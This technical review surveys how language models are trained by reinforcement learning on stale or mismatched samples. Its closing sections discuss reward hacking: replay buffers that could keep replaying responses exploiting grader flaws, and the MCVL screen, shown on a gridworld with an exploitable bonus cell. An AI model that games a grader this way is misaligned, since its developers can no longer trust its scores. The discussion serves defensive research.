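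(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KLᵢₜ ]

Lᵢ is the number of tokens in the response and ρᵢₜ is the importance ratio of token t. The clipping comes from PPO. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes moving away from a frozen reference model, and some later variants leave it out.

GRPO has no value estimates, so it cannot diverge through bootstrapping as Q-learning can. Old responses can still bias its updates, because they appear in different proportions than they would in samples from the current model. As in PPO, the ratios correct for changes in the probability of each token given the text before it, but not for changes in the probability of that text.

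### Why sampling and training run separately

A model has to generate a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, whereas a trainer can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. Sampling therefore takes much of the training time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which sampling took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In their own tests, which had shorter responses, it took 49% to 58%.

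Developers use an inference engine such as vLLM for sampling and a different engine for training, often on separate machines. If the trainer waits until every response in a batch is finished, the longest response holds up everything else. Asynchronous systems avoid this by letting the samplers keep generating responses while the trainer updates the model, but the model then trains on older samples.

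### Where the lag comes from

Some lag arises even when sampling is synchronous. If the trainer splits a batch into four parts and makes one update on each, the fourth update uses responses from a model three updates old. PPO's clipping was designed for small lags of this kind.

Lag also grows when the samplers receive new weights only occasionally. Zhou and colleagues let users set how often the samplers fetch new weights and how old a response may be when the trainer uses it. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on programming problems, with samplers that fetched every 16th version. Raising the age limit from 16 versions to 32 cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds, because the samplers and trainer waited for each other less. The reward rose about as much per step, so training progressed faster. In other tests, with a model of 3 billion parameters and only ten samples, high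 staleness slowed learning both per step and in real time.

AReaL, which Wei Fu and colleagues released in 2025, instead limits how far sampling can run ahead of training and uses the oldest waiting responses first. A tight limit keeps the data fresh but can leave machines idle.

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared several limits on how many versions old a training response could be, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly the loosest, which allowed responses up to eight versions old.

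They also measured where the lag builds up. In systems that update the samplers while they are writing, one response can contain tokens from several versions of the model. Suppose token t came from version vₜ, the trainer had reached version c when the response was finished, and it uses the response at version j. The average lag over the T tokens is

(1/T) Σₜ (c − vₜ) + (j − c)

The first term is the lag that builds up during generation, and the second is the lag added while the finished response waits to be used. For example, if version 10 generated the first 600 tokens of a response, version 12 generated the last 400, and the response was used at version 15, generation adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 versions of lag and waiting adds 15 − 12 = 3.

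Responses wait longer when the samplers produce them faster than the trainer can use them. If each update uses 144 responses and 432 are waiting, a new response waits about three updates on average. The backlog makes the data older without making training faster, since the trainer is already fully occupied.

PACE, the remedy proposed by Li, Ling and colleagues, discards surplus responses. If the pool should hold 150 responses and holds 200, the target is to reject a quarter of them. PACE rejects those with the largest lag, but it gives less weight to generation lag if the updated model still assigns similar probabilities to the part already written. Without this adjustment, the filter would tend to remove long responses, which often belong to harder problems.

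The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The second task uses a smaller model, which can run code while it reasons.

| Method | Mathematics | Mathematics with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Filter by generation lag | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| Filter by total lag | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

In a timing test on six GPUs, an update took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28 with PACE. Filtering recovered the lost accuracy and kept most of the time saved. On the first task, a filter that ignored waiting lag didn't help, so it mattered which responses the filter removed and not just how many. On the second task, the same filter produced most of the gain. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same problems, which probably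 inflates every method's score somewhat.

### The same weights, different probabilities

Even with no lag, the two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token. This *training-inference mismatch* comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because 2.5 rounds down to 2. The engines add in different orders because they divide the work differently.

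The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts process a token, and so produce a much larger difference in the output.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether such differences can ruin training by themselves. It compared vLLM with VeXact, a new sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's exactly. Both runs used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so no samples came from an earlier version of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the vLLM run improved until step 280 and then declined. Its training reward dropped from 0.57 to 0.26 and its score on competition mathematics from 0.29 to 0.07. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a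 reward of 0.75 and a mathematics score of 0.53.

The average disagreement in these experiments was small, but a few tokens had probabilities that differed by a factor of almost 3. In one response, the sampler followed "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

With GRPO, the effect depends on which old probability goes into the importance ratio. Let π be the trainer's current probability for a token, p the trainer's probability before the update, and q the probability that the sampler recorded. Then

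π/q = (π/p) × (p/q)

The first factor on the right measures how far the update has moved the policy, and the second measures how much the old policy's probabilities differ between the trainer and the sampler. Some systems recompute p and use π/p, which leaves out the second factor. Others divide by the recorded q, which includes both.

Both versions failed on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, while VeXact kept the training reward at about 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to almost zero after about 1,665 steps. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

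The recorded version has the right ratio, but the trainer still improves the model as computed with its own arithmetic, and that improvement may not carry over to the sampler. The researchers checked this over the first ten steps of another run and found that the probability moved opposite to the sign of the advantage for 17.3% of tokens, compared with none with VeXact.

Developers often watch for trouble by monitoring the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, but this also failed as a warning in the recomputed version. The KL divergence between the trainer's current probabilities and its recomputed ones stayed close to VeXact's value for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. A developer who saw only the falling reward might suspect reward hacking or a bad learning rate.

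### When one token is enough

Averaging over tokens can hide the most important mismatches between the sampler and the trainer. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes training a model to answer questions about images. Collapse often began with a severe mismatch in a few tokens of a response, sometimes only one. The sampler gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the trainer gave it as little as 0.01. For the other tokens in the response, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001.

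In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single odd token with a difference of 0.4 raises the average difference only from 0.001 to 0.0014. But the rest of the response depends on that token and can turn into nonsense. If training makes such tokens more likely, later responses contain more of them. As odd tokens became more common, the model's output became more random and its updates grew larger, and the reward eventually fell. Because these increases happened together, the measurements alone do not prove that the odd tokens came first.

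To fix the problem, the team discarded a whole response if the two probabilities differed by more than a set amount for any token. It also discarded responses with unusually random text. Two corrections based on importance ratios had delayed the problem by only a few training steps.

### Drift towards the sampler

Marek and Ryabinin explain why small mismatches can build up. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and every response earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero. Let p be the trainer's probability of A and q the sampler's. If one adjustable number controls the choice, an A pushes it up by 1 − p and a B pushes it down by p, so the average push is

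q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the average push is 0.1 towards A. If the sampler never changed, the push would end once the trainer also chose A 60% of the time. But the sampler receives the trainer's new weights. If its rounding always favours A, it will still choose A more often than the updated trainer does, so the push will continue. Marek and Ryabinin call this push *drift*. It explains why a model can learn safely from a fixed set of another model's responses, yet collapse when it learns from a slightly distorted copy of itself.

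Subtracting the group's average reward reduces drift but does not remove it. A half-finished response that is likely to end in a correct answer has a positive expected advantage, so training still pulls the model towards what the sampler tends to write next, even when that choice has no effect on the answer.

Their remedy, *score centring*, subtracts the average push at every token. In the example, an A now pushes up by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and a B pushes down by 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Calculating the average exactly would require storing the sampler's probability for every possible next token, which could take 20 terabytes for a large batch. Storing probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens worked as well in their tests and added less than 1% to the running time.

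The experiments used a sampler with very low numerical precision to make drift visible in short runs. With mild rounding, a model with 30 billion parameters trained stably even without a correction. With the most severe rounding, score centring reached a training accuracy of 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method stayed below 5%.

In another test, on a smaller model, the sampler had full precision but received new weights only every 64 steps. Training with PPO's clipping did not collapse under this lag, although it did when the sampler's precision was low. Combining score centring with importance ratios gave the best results. Centring removes drift but still averages over the responses the old policy tended to produce, which importance ratios partly correct.

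### Truncating, masking and matching the numbers

*Truncated importance sampling* multiplies each token's contribution by

min( p/q, C )

where C is a cap, often 2. It resembles the truncated ratios of Retrace and V-trace, but here it corrects for the sampler's numerical errors, or for its lag, or for both. *Masking* removes tokens whose ratios fall outside a set range, and some methods reject whole responses.

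Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that p/q depends on the model's confidence as well as on the size of the disagreement. They measured the disagreement as a ratio of odds, where the odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens. If the trainer's odds are d times the sampler's, then

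p/q = p + (1 − p)d

If d = 3, p/q is 1.2 for a token with p = 0.9 and 2.8 for one with p = 0.1. A cap of 2 truncates only the second ratio, although the engines differ equally on both tokens. The proposed method, calibrated importance sampling, therefore uses a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which is 1.23 for the first token and 3.07 for the second.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and tested them on five sets of problems. Each trained score averages three runs.

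| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio p/q | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masked | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| More precise number format | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Calibrated sampling had the highest average on each model, but it beat masking by less than a point, and scores often varied by about that much between runs. Every model improved even when trained without any correction, so the table compares corrections for a mismatch too mild to cause collapse.

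The exact ratio removes the bias but is unstable. In one trained model, tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratios' variance. But too low a cap is much worse. Truncating the ratio at 1 left the Qwen1.5 model with 8.8% accuracy, far below its accuracy before training. Espeholt and colleagues had found a cap of 1 best for V-trace, so a cap that suits game-playing agents may work badly for language models.

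Making the engines' calculations match addresses the cause instead. VeXact does this completely, but its fixed order of calculation makes it somewhat slower. Zhou and colleagues recompute the old probabilities and also make the trainer follow the sampler's sequence of operations more closely, which slowed their whole system by less than 10%. A more precise number format reduces rounding errors but cannot guarantee that a mixture-of-experts model will use the same experts in both engines.

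In the VeXact experiments on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a correction that combined truncation with the rejection of badly mismatched responses closely followed the exactly matched reference run. The researchers could choose a combination that worked because they had that run to compare it with, and most developers don't have one.

### Probe the Harness: correct logs, wrong comparison

In October 2026, *Probe the Harness*, by Taiheng Pan of the University of Melbourne, showed how easily such comparisons can go wrong. Pan had developed SAN, a method that needs no probabilities from the sampler and gives less weight to tokens that are less likely under the current model than the average token in the response. In Pan's tests, SAN outperformed PPO clipping and truncated importance sampling in both training systems. A line-by-line review of the scripts and logs then found four problems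 in the *harness*, the code that delays the samples, configures each run and calculates the losses.

The main experiments trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, usually for 100 updates. They used verl, an open-source training library, and sent new weights to the sampler only every 64 or 96 updates. With the 96-update interval, the first 96 updates all used responses from the initial model.

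In the runs labelled "PPO clip", the trainer computed the importance ratio relative to probabilities it had recomputed just before each update. Each batch received only one update, so π and p came from the same weights, the ratio was exactly 1 for every token, and clipping could not affect any token. The logged *clip fraction*, the share of tokens affected by clipping, was exactly zero at every update in all of these runs.

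The clip fraction was zero even though the sampler's recorded probabilities showed that the policy had moved far. With the 96-update interval, the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer reached 7 to 9 per token before the refresh. The sampler had therefore given a typical sampled token more than a thousand times the probability that the trainer now gave it. The ratio didn't use the recorded probabilities, so the supposed PPO runs were in fact GRPO without any correction for old data.

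The table shows the final accuracy of each run. Each method was run with the same three data orders. SAN⁺ adds a frozen reference model to SAN.

| Weights sent every | Uncorrected GRPO | Truncated importance sampling | SAN⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 updates | 74%, 78%, 78% | 76%, 79%, 81% | 79%, 79%, 78% |
| 96 updates | 11%, 28%, 10% | 76%, 78%, 79% | 77%, 75%, 77% |

At the longer interval, uncorrected GRPO climbed to 73% or 74%, then fell sharply after update 80. A developer who stopped there would have seen a run that looked healthy, with a clip fraction of zero. Truncated importance sampling, which did use the sampler's probabilities, prevented the fall.

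The second problem affected the runs with truncated importance sampling at the 64-update interval. The launch script stored the random seed for the data order in a variable, then overwrote that variable when it turned on importance sampling, so the three runs had different labels but used the same data order. Correcting this reduced the SAN family's average lead to 0.9 percentage points.

The third problem was in a separate single-GPU system, where a replay queue supplied batches that were up to 32 updates old. The queue was supposed to provide a different batch for each update, but while it filled up, it reused its first batch of 48 responses for the first 33 updates. As a result, the trainer used only 68 different batches over 100 updates. The logged age of the data still rose from 0 to 32 as planned, because the first batch was ageing. Only a record of which batch each update used would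 have revealed the repetition.

With this queue, the reward under truncated importance sampling fell to almost zero in all four runs of the main comparison. When Taiheng Pan filled the queue with different batches before training, the reward reached 0.70 in both new runs, although the data were just as old. The collapse therefore required repetition, though it had looked like harm from staleness. The cause was harder to spot because the collapse came after update 50, long after the repetition had ended. SAN scored about the same with either queue. Larger models trained with the faulty queue did not collapse, so repetition was not always enough to cause collapse.

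The fourth problem was that the code for two variants of SAN did not divide the loss by the quantities given in their written description. This did not change any results, but a comparison intended to test one design choice had tested two.

These problems arose without a false reward, an intruder or an agent that tampered with its training. The logged numbers were accurate but did not measure what a reader would assume. Someone sabotaging a rival method could have produced the same logs, so normal-looking logs do not rule out manipulation. Pan's checks include comparing current probabilities with those the sampler recorded, counting distinct batches, printing the settings each run actually used, and testing the code for each loss against its equation.

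The study used one dataset, few runs per setting and mostly one model, and it examined only one researcher's code, so it cannot show how common such problems are. The published studies of stale data that Taiheng Pan checked did compute the ratio against the sampler's probabilities. The corrections also did not settle which method is better. SAN and truncated importance sampling finished about level on verl, but SAN still led by 7 to 10 points on the single GPU. The two systems differ in at least five ways, including the learning rate and the batch size, and no test has yet separated the effects of these differences.

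## From 2025: how far old language-model samples can be reused

Language-model trainers usually discard each response after one update. Reusing responses could save much of the sampling time, but researchers disagree about how old a response can safely be.

Using a response once, long after the model wrote it, carries different risks from using the same response several times. In *Probe the Harness*, truncated importance sampling worked with responses up to 32 updates old, and training collapsed only when the faulty queue had also repeated a batch. Most other studies of old responses test age without repetition.

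### The case for fresh samples

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, varied the number of updates between rounds of sampling. With 16 updates per round, for example, the last update uses responses 15 updates old. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,600 updates using GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO. DAPO has a higher upper clipping limit than GRPO, and GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response. They also ran each method with their own correction, selective importance sampling (SIS). The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

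| Method | 4 updates per round | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with SIS | 52.6% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| DAPO with SIS | 55.1% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| GSPO | 52.4% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| GSPO with SIS | 53.5% | 52.2% | 50.2% |

All six methods did worse with 16 updates per round than with 4. But plain GRPO dropped by only half a point, and three of the methods did not decline steadily.

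SIS gives each token a random test, which it passes with probability equal to its importance ratio divided by the largest ratio among the likely next tokens. Tokens that pass get a weight of 1, and the rest keep their ratio as their weight. Li and colleagues argue that this adds no bias, because the tokens that pass are distributed exactly as if the current policy had chosen them. They are right about those tokens, but the test also changes the mix of tokens that fail, so the old ratios are no longer the right weights for them.

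Suppose the old policy chose tokens A and B equally often and the current policy chooses A 60% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A always passes and B passes two-thirds of the time, so their average weights are 1 and 0.93. After weighting, A makes up 52% of the data instead of 60%. SIS's gains of 1.1 to 4.1 points may therefore come more from steadier weights than from an exact correction.

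### The case that clipping wastes old samples

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, trained six models on responses at least 256 updates old and roughly matched the accuracy of training on fresh ones. They held each batch back for 256 updates and then used it once. For the first 256 updates, each model trained on responses from its original version.

Under these conditions, standard GRPO's average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems was 2.6 to 10.6 points lower, depending on the model, than when it trained on responses at most three updates old. When Zheng and colleagues removed the clipping, the models at first learned much better from the old data, sometimes as well as from fresh data, but then collapsed. The old responses evidently still contained a useful signal that clipping had blocked.

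Clipping affected 1.22% of tokens in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.05% when the data was fresh. An analysis of 90 million tokens from a smaller model suggests why clipping so few tokens matters. Tokens with ratios far from 1 tended to occur where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, and they included words such as "First", "Thus" and "simplify", which often begin a step of reasoning.

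Their alternative, M2PO, limits the average of (log ρ)² over the tokens that clipping could affect. If the average exceeds 0.04, M2PO drops the tokens with the largest values, one at a time, until the average is low enough. Without the squaring, the logarithms of ratios such as 2 and ½ would cancel out in the average.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 such tokens, all from good responses, and 50 of them have a ratio of 1.5 while the rest have a ratio of 1. Clipping at 1.2 would remove the gradient from all 50. M2PO keeps them because the squared logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the batch, is only 0.008. If ten of the other tokens had a ratio of 10, the average would be 0.061, and M2PO would drop five of those ten.

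M2PO with responses 256 updates old scored higher than GRPO with fresh responses on five of the six models. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% with M2PO, compared with 51.6% for GRPO on fresh responses and 47.0% for GRPO on old ones. On the sixth model, M2PO scored half a point lower than GRPO on fresh responses.

This comparison varies both the objective and the age of the data. M2PO might do better with fresh responses, so matching GRPO does not show that age does no harm. The SIS results are more informative about the effect of age because the objective is fixed. Going from 4 to 16 updates per round still lowered performance by between 0.7 and 3.4 points.

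The collapse may be quite predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds followed nearly identical curves and then all collapsed on the same batch of responses.

### Why old failures are dangerous

Training lowers the probability of the tokens in a response that scores below its group's average. If the response is old, the model may already have become unlikely to write it.

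Suppose a model calculates a raw score for each of three possible next tokens, and these scores give them probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. An update that pushes down the 1% token changes the three scores in the proportions +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, so the token the model already preferred gains most. Pushing down the 90% token instead changes the scores by −0.10, +0.09 and +0.01, which makes the probabilities more even. Repeatedly pushing down unlikely tokens therefore makes the model's output less varied. The push on a token's score also does not fade as its probability approaches zero, unless the importance ratio shrinks it.

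Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, found that low-scoring responses accounted for most of the training tokens and most of the update. They suggest this is because models write longer responses to hard problems and fail often early in training. As the data got older, the output lost variety faster and training became less stable, sometimes ending in collapse. Clipping made the loss of variety worse, because it often blocked updates that would have made rare but useful tokens more likely.

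BAPO adjusts the clipping limits for every batch until the good responses contribute at least 40% of the loss. The upper limit starts at 1.2 and can rise to 3.0, which lets good tokens gain more probability. The lower limit starts at 0.6 and can rise to 0.9. The trainer stops pushing a bad token down once it has lost two-fifths of its old probability at 0.6, or a tenth at 0.9.

Xi and colleagues report that BAPO outperformed GRPO at each level of staleness they tested with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their main scores are for the American competition AIME:

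| Model | Competition | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 78.8% | 80.0% |

Each year's competition has 30 problems, so none of these gaps is worth more than one problem.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, traced the damage from reusing old samples to particular parts of a response. They made 1,024 updates per round of sampling and widened the clipping range to between 0 and 5. The model learned quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the importance ratios of tokens in low-scoring responses dropped sharply.

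Removing the tokens that came after those that had become extremely unlikely, with ratios below a threshold such as 1/10,000, prevented the collapse. Removing only the unlikely tokens themselves did not. GRPO multiplies each token's contribution to the update by its ratio, so these tokens already had almost no influence.

Suppose the tenth token of a failed response has a ratio of 1/10,000 and all the others have a ratio of 1. The current model would almost never write the first ten tokens, so a full correction would give the eleventh token a weight of 1/10,000. GRPO uses only the eleventh token's own ratio and gives it a weight of 1, which is 10,000 times too large. Clipping does not correct this weight, because a ratio of 1 is within the clipping range.

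### Sampling only four times

The remedy, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clipping range but discards the whole of a low-scoring response if any of its tokens has a ratio below the threshold. Tian and colleagues trained five models for 4,096 updates each. Standard GRPO collected new responses every 4 updates, or 1,024 times in all, while μ-GRPO did so four times. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with total training time on four GPUs in brackets.

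| Model | GRPO, every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | M2PO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% (22.7 h) | 18.3% (19.3 h) | 21.4% (21.3 h) | 22.9% (18.6 h) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% (23.7 h) | 41.8% (17.9 h) | 46.8% (20.2 h) | 48.0% (18.1 h) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% (20.5 h) | 25.5% (13.3 h) | 28.1% (24.2 h) | 29.7% (12.4 h) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% (58.2 h) | 41.2% (23.6 h) | 50.1% (49.7 h) | 48.2% (25.9 h) |
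| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% (61.9 h) | 60.2% (54.5 h) | 67.8% (68.3 h) | 68.6% (51.3 h) |

μ-GRPO beat standard GRPO on four of the five models, although on three of them the lead was less than a point. On Qwen3-8B it lost two points but finished in less than half the time. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same problems.

Another test varied the age of the data while keeping the μ-GRPO objective and the number of updates the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.3% with eight rounds of sampling, 48.0% with four, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. With one round, every response came from the model as it was before this training, yet the score was only 2.3 points below the best. A model can therefore learn a lot from old responses, but occasionally sampling new ones still helps.

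The method also worked when sampling and training ran at the same time. With a maximum lag of 1,024 updates instead of 4, accuracy was almost unchanged (47.7% against 47.9%) and training took 17.4 hours instead of 22.3. The trainer spent 0.6% of its time waiting for responses, down from 24.2%.

### An objective without importance ratios

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, stopped weighting old responses altogether. They set the model a different goal, which is to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to the policy that wrote the responses. A constant β sets how much closeness matters. If q(y) is the probability that the sampler gave to response y, and r(y) is the reward, the best policy for this goal is

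π*(y) = q(y) · exp[ (r(y) − V) / β ]

where V = β ln(average of exp(r/β) over the sampler's responses). Taking logarithms gives β ln(π*(y)/q(y)) = r(y) − V. Their method, OAPL, trains the model to satisfy this equation by minimising

[ β ln( π(y)/q(y) ) − (r(y) − V) ]²

It estimates V from the group of responses to the same prompt. The formula compares the two policies' probabilities but never multiplies an update by their ratio. If V is exact, the best policy is the same whichever responses the trainer uses, so old responses need no reweighting.

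Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, the other six earn 0, and β = 1. Then V is 0.36, and the objective is satisfied when each correct response is 1.90 times as likely as it was under the sampler and each wrong one is 0.70 times as likely. If training lowers a wrong response's probability below that level, the next update on that response raises it again, whereas GRPO's clipping can only stop lowering it.

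In practice, Ritter and colleagues used separate values of β for V and for the squared term. In mathematics, they tried 1 or 5 for V and 0.01 or 0.001 for the squared term. With 1 and 0.01, the target probability of a wrong response in the example is about e⁻³⁶ times its old probability, rather than 0.70 times. For a response of 10,000 tokens, this is a reduction of only about 0.4% per token. However, no policy could meet such targets for every possible response, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its result.

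In mathematics, the researchers used OAPL to train a model with 4 billion parameters, refreshing the sampler every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used importance sampling and responses at most one update old. Over three runs of each method, OAPL scored higher on three competitions, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. GRPO's output lost much of its variety during training, while OAPL's did not. OAPL also trained stably when the sampler was refreshed every 100 updates.

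The largest lag was about 400 updates, in a programming test. The researchers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder, an existing system trained with a variant of GRPO. Their trained model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 problems. They trained it on about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder.

This second comparison is between two complete training recipes, so it can't isolate the effect of the objective. The OAPL run left out problems that the starting model never solved, and its score is the best of four checkpoints. The researchers also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured.

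### The return of the replay buffer

The programming test also reused data in the strict sense, since its second stage went through the same responses four times. Replay buffers make such reuse routine, but copying them from game-playing agents has worked badly for language models. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* found that ordinary prioritised replay had a lower peak score than training without replay on all seven tasks tested, which included web search, puzzles and mathematics. Prioritised replay kept drawing high-priority responses long after the model had changed.

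The proposed fix, FreshPER, stores up to 50,000 complete episodes, each with its reward and the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. The priority of an episode is

(|r| + a small constant) × exp(−age/τ)

where age is counted in training steps and τ is usually 500. The exponential form comes from the effective sample size, which shrinks at least exponentially as the KL divergence between the old and current policies grows. FreshPER assumes that this divergence grows steadily with age. It has no fixed age limit, but when the buffer is full, it removes the episode with the lowest priority. Sampling raises priorities to the power 0.6, so an episode 500 steps old is about 55% as likely to be drawn as a new one with the same reward.

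FreshPER had the highest peak score on all seven tasks. Its success rate on the search task was 74%, compared with 51% without replay and 34% with ordinary prioritised replay. In competition mathematics the three rates were 24%, 21% and 17%. The best τ depended on the task. On a box-pushing puzzle, the score was 2.30 with τ = 500 and −0.90 with τ = 1,500, which was no better than without ageing. Replay gave no benefit on two tasks that were already easy for the model.

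*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes every response more than ten training steps old. Its buffer stores individual responses rather than whole groups and prioritizes them by the size of their advantages. Each batch keeps all its fresh responses and adds half as many from the buffer.

On five sets of mathematics problems, this raised average accuracy from 11.2% to 11.8% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 15.9% to 16.5% for one with 1.7 billion, and from 27.8% to 29.4% for one with 4 billion. The largest gain is the least certain, because scores for the 4-billion-parameter model varied by one to two points between runs. With that model, two simpler buffers that mixed old and fresh responses in one pool did worse than training without replay.

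### Fewer samples or less computation

Saving samples is different from saving computation. μ-GRPO generates as many responses as standard GRPO, but it saves time by generating them in a few large rounds, so the GPUs switch less often between sampling and training. Across the five models, training was 1.5 times as fast on average. OAPL's programming run needed less than a third as many responses as DeepCoder, but that figure does not count the extra passes over the second set.

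FreshPER follows each update on fresh data with two on replayed data, so it does about three times as much training per round of sampling. Suppose a round without replay takes 100 units of time, 70 for sampling and 30 for training. If a replayed update takes as long as a fresh one, a FreshPER round takes 70 + 90 = 160 units, so FreshPER saves time only if it reaches the same score in fewer than 63% as many rounds. The extra training could be worthwhile when every episode involves slow searches or other tools, but less so when sampling is fast. By the same calculation, a round with the buffer that Yoo and colleagues use would take up to 115 units, since the buffer makes each batch up to 50% larger.

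### Would a buffer replay reward hacks?

A buffer that favours high rewards could also favour responses that earned them by exploiting a flaw in the grader. This risk is an inference from the sampling rules, not a measured effect, because the experiments with these two buffers mostly used rewards based on a final answer or the outcome of a game, which leave few flaws to exploit.

FreshPER sets an episode's priority using the reward recorded when the episode was collected, so a hack with a reward of 1 would get the same priority as a genuine success and a far higher one than a failure with a reward of 0. If the designers later fixed the grader, the buffer would keep replaying the hack until its priority faded, unless they also relabelled the stored rewards and recalculated the priorities.

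Priorities based on advantages could favour hacks most when they are new. Suppose one of eight responses to a hard problem passes by exploiting a flaw and the other seven are legitimate attempts that fail. The hack has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38, so with the settings of Yoo and colleagues the hack is 2.65 times as likely to be replayed as any one failure. Their age limit would contain the damage, since responses are replayed only about 0.5 times on average before they expire.

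If the hack spread to seven of the eight responses, the one honest failure would have an advantage of −2.65. The buffer would prioritise that response, and each replay would make honest attempts less likely.

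## From 2025: screening experience for reward hacking before learning from it

One way to stop a buffer from replaying hacks is to check each new record before the learner trains on it and exclude any that would teach it to hack.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents such a screen for agents that learn Q-values. The method, MCVL, extends current-reward-function optimisation from planning to learning. The agent uses its current reward model and values to judge how it would behave after learning from a new transition.

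### Training with and without the new transition

An MCVL agent has a reward model, which learns to predict the observed reward from the state and action, as well as its Q-values. Each new transition goes through these steps:

1. MCVL compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, the transition enters the buffer without further checks.
2. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the agent's networks and trains both on the buffer for the same number of updates. One copy also gets the new transition in every batch.
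3. Both copies then act from the same starting states, and MCVL scores their behaviour.
4. If the copy that learned from the new transition scores at least as high as the other, the transition enters the buffer. If not, MCVL discards it and restarts the episode.
5. The real agent and its reward model train on a batch from the buffer.

The score of a rollout of n steps is

Σₜ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

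where the sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1 and R̂ is the reward model. MCVL averages this over several rollouts. The reward model and the Q-values stay fixed during the test, so a transition with a surprisingly large reward can change how a copy behaves but not how MCVL scores that behaviour.

Opryshko and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld called Box Moving. The agent walks up and down a corridor where arrows on the floor move a box. The designers want the box to go up. In the full version, a faulty cell at the bottom gives the agent an extra reward of 5 each time it steps there, and an agent that keeps collecting this bonus pushes the box down. The agent first trains in a safe version without the bonus.

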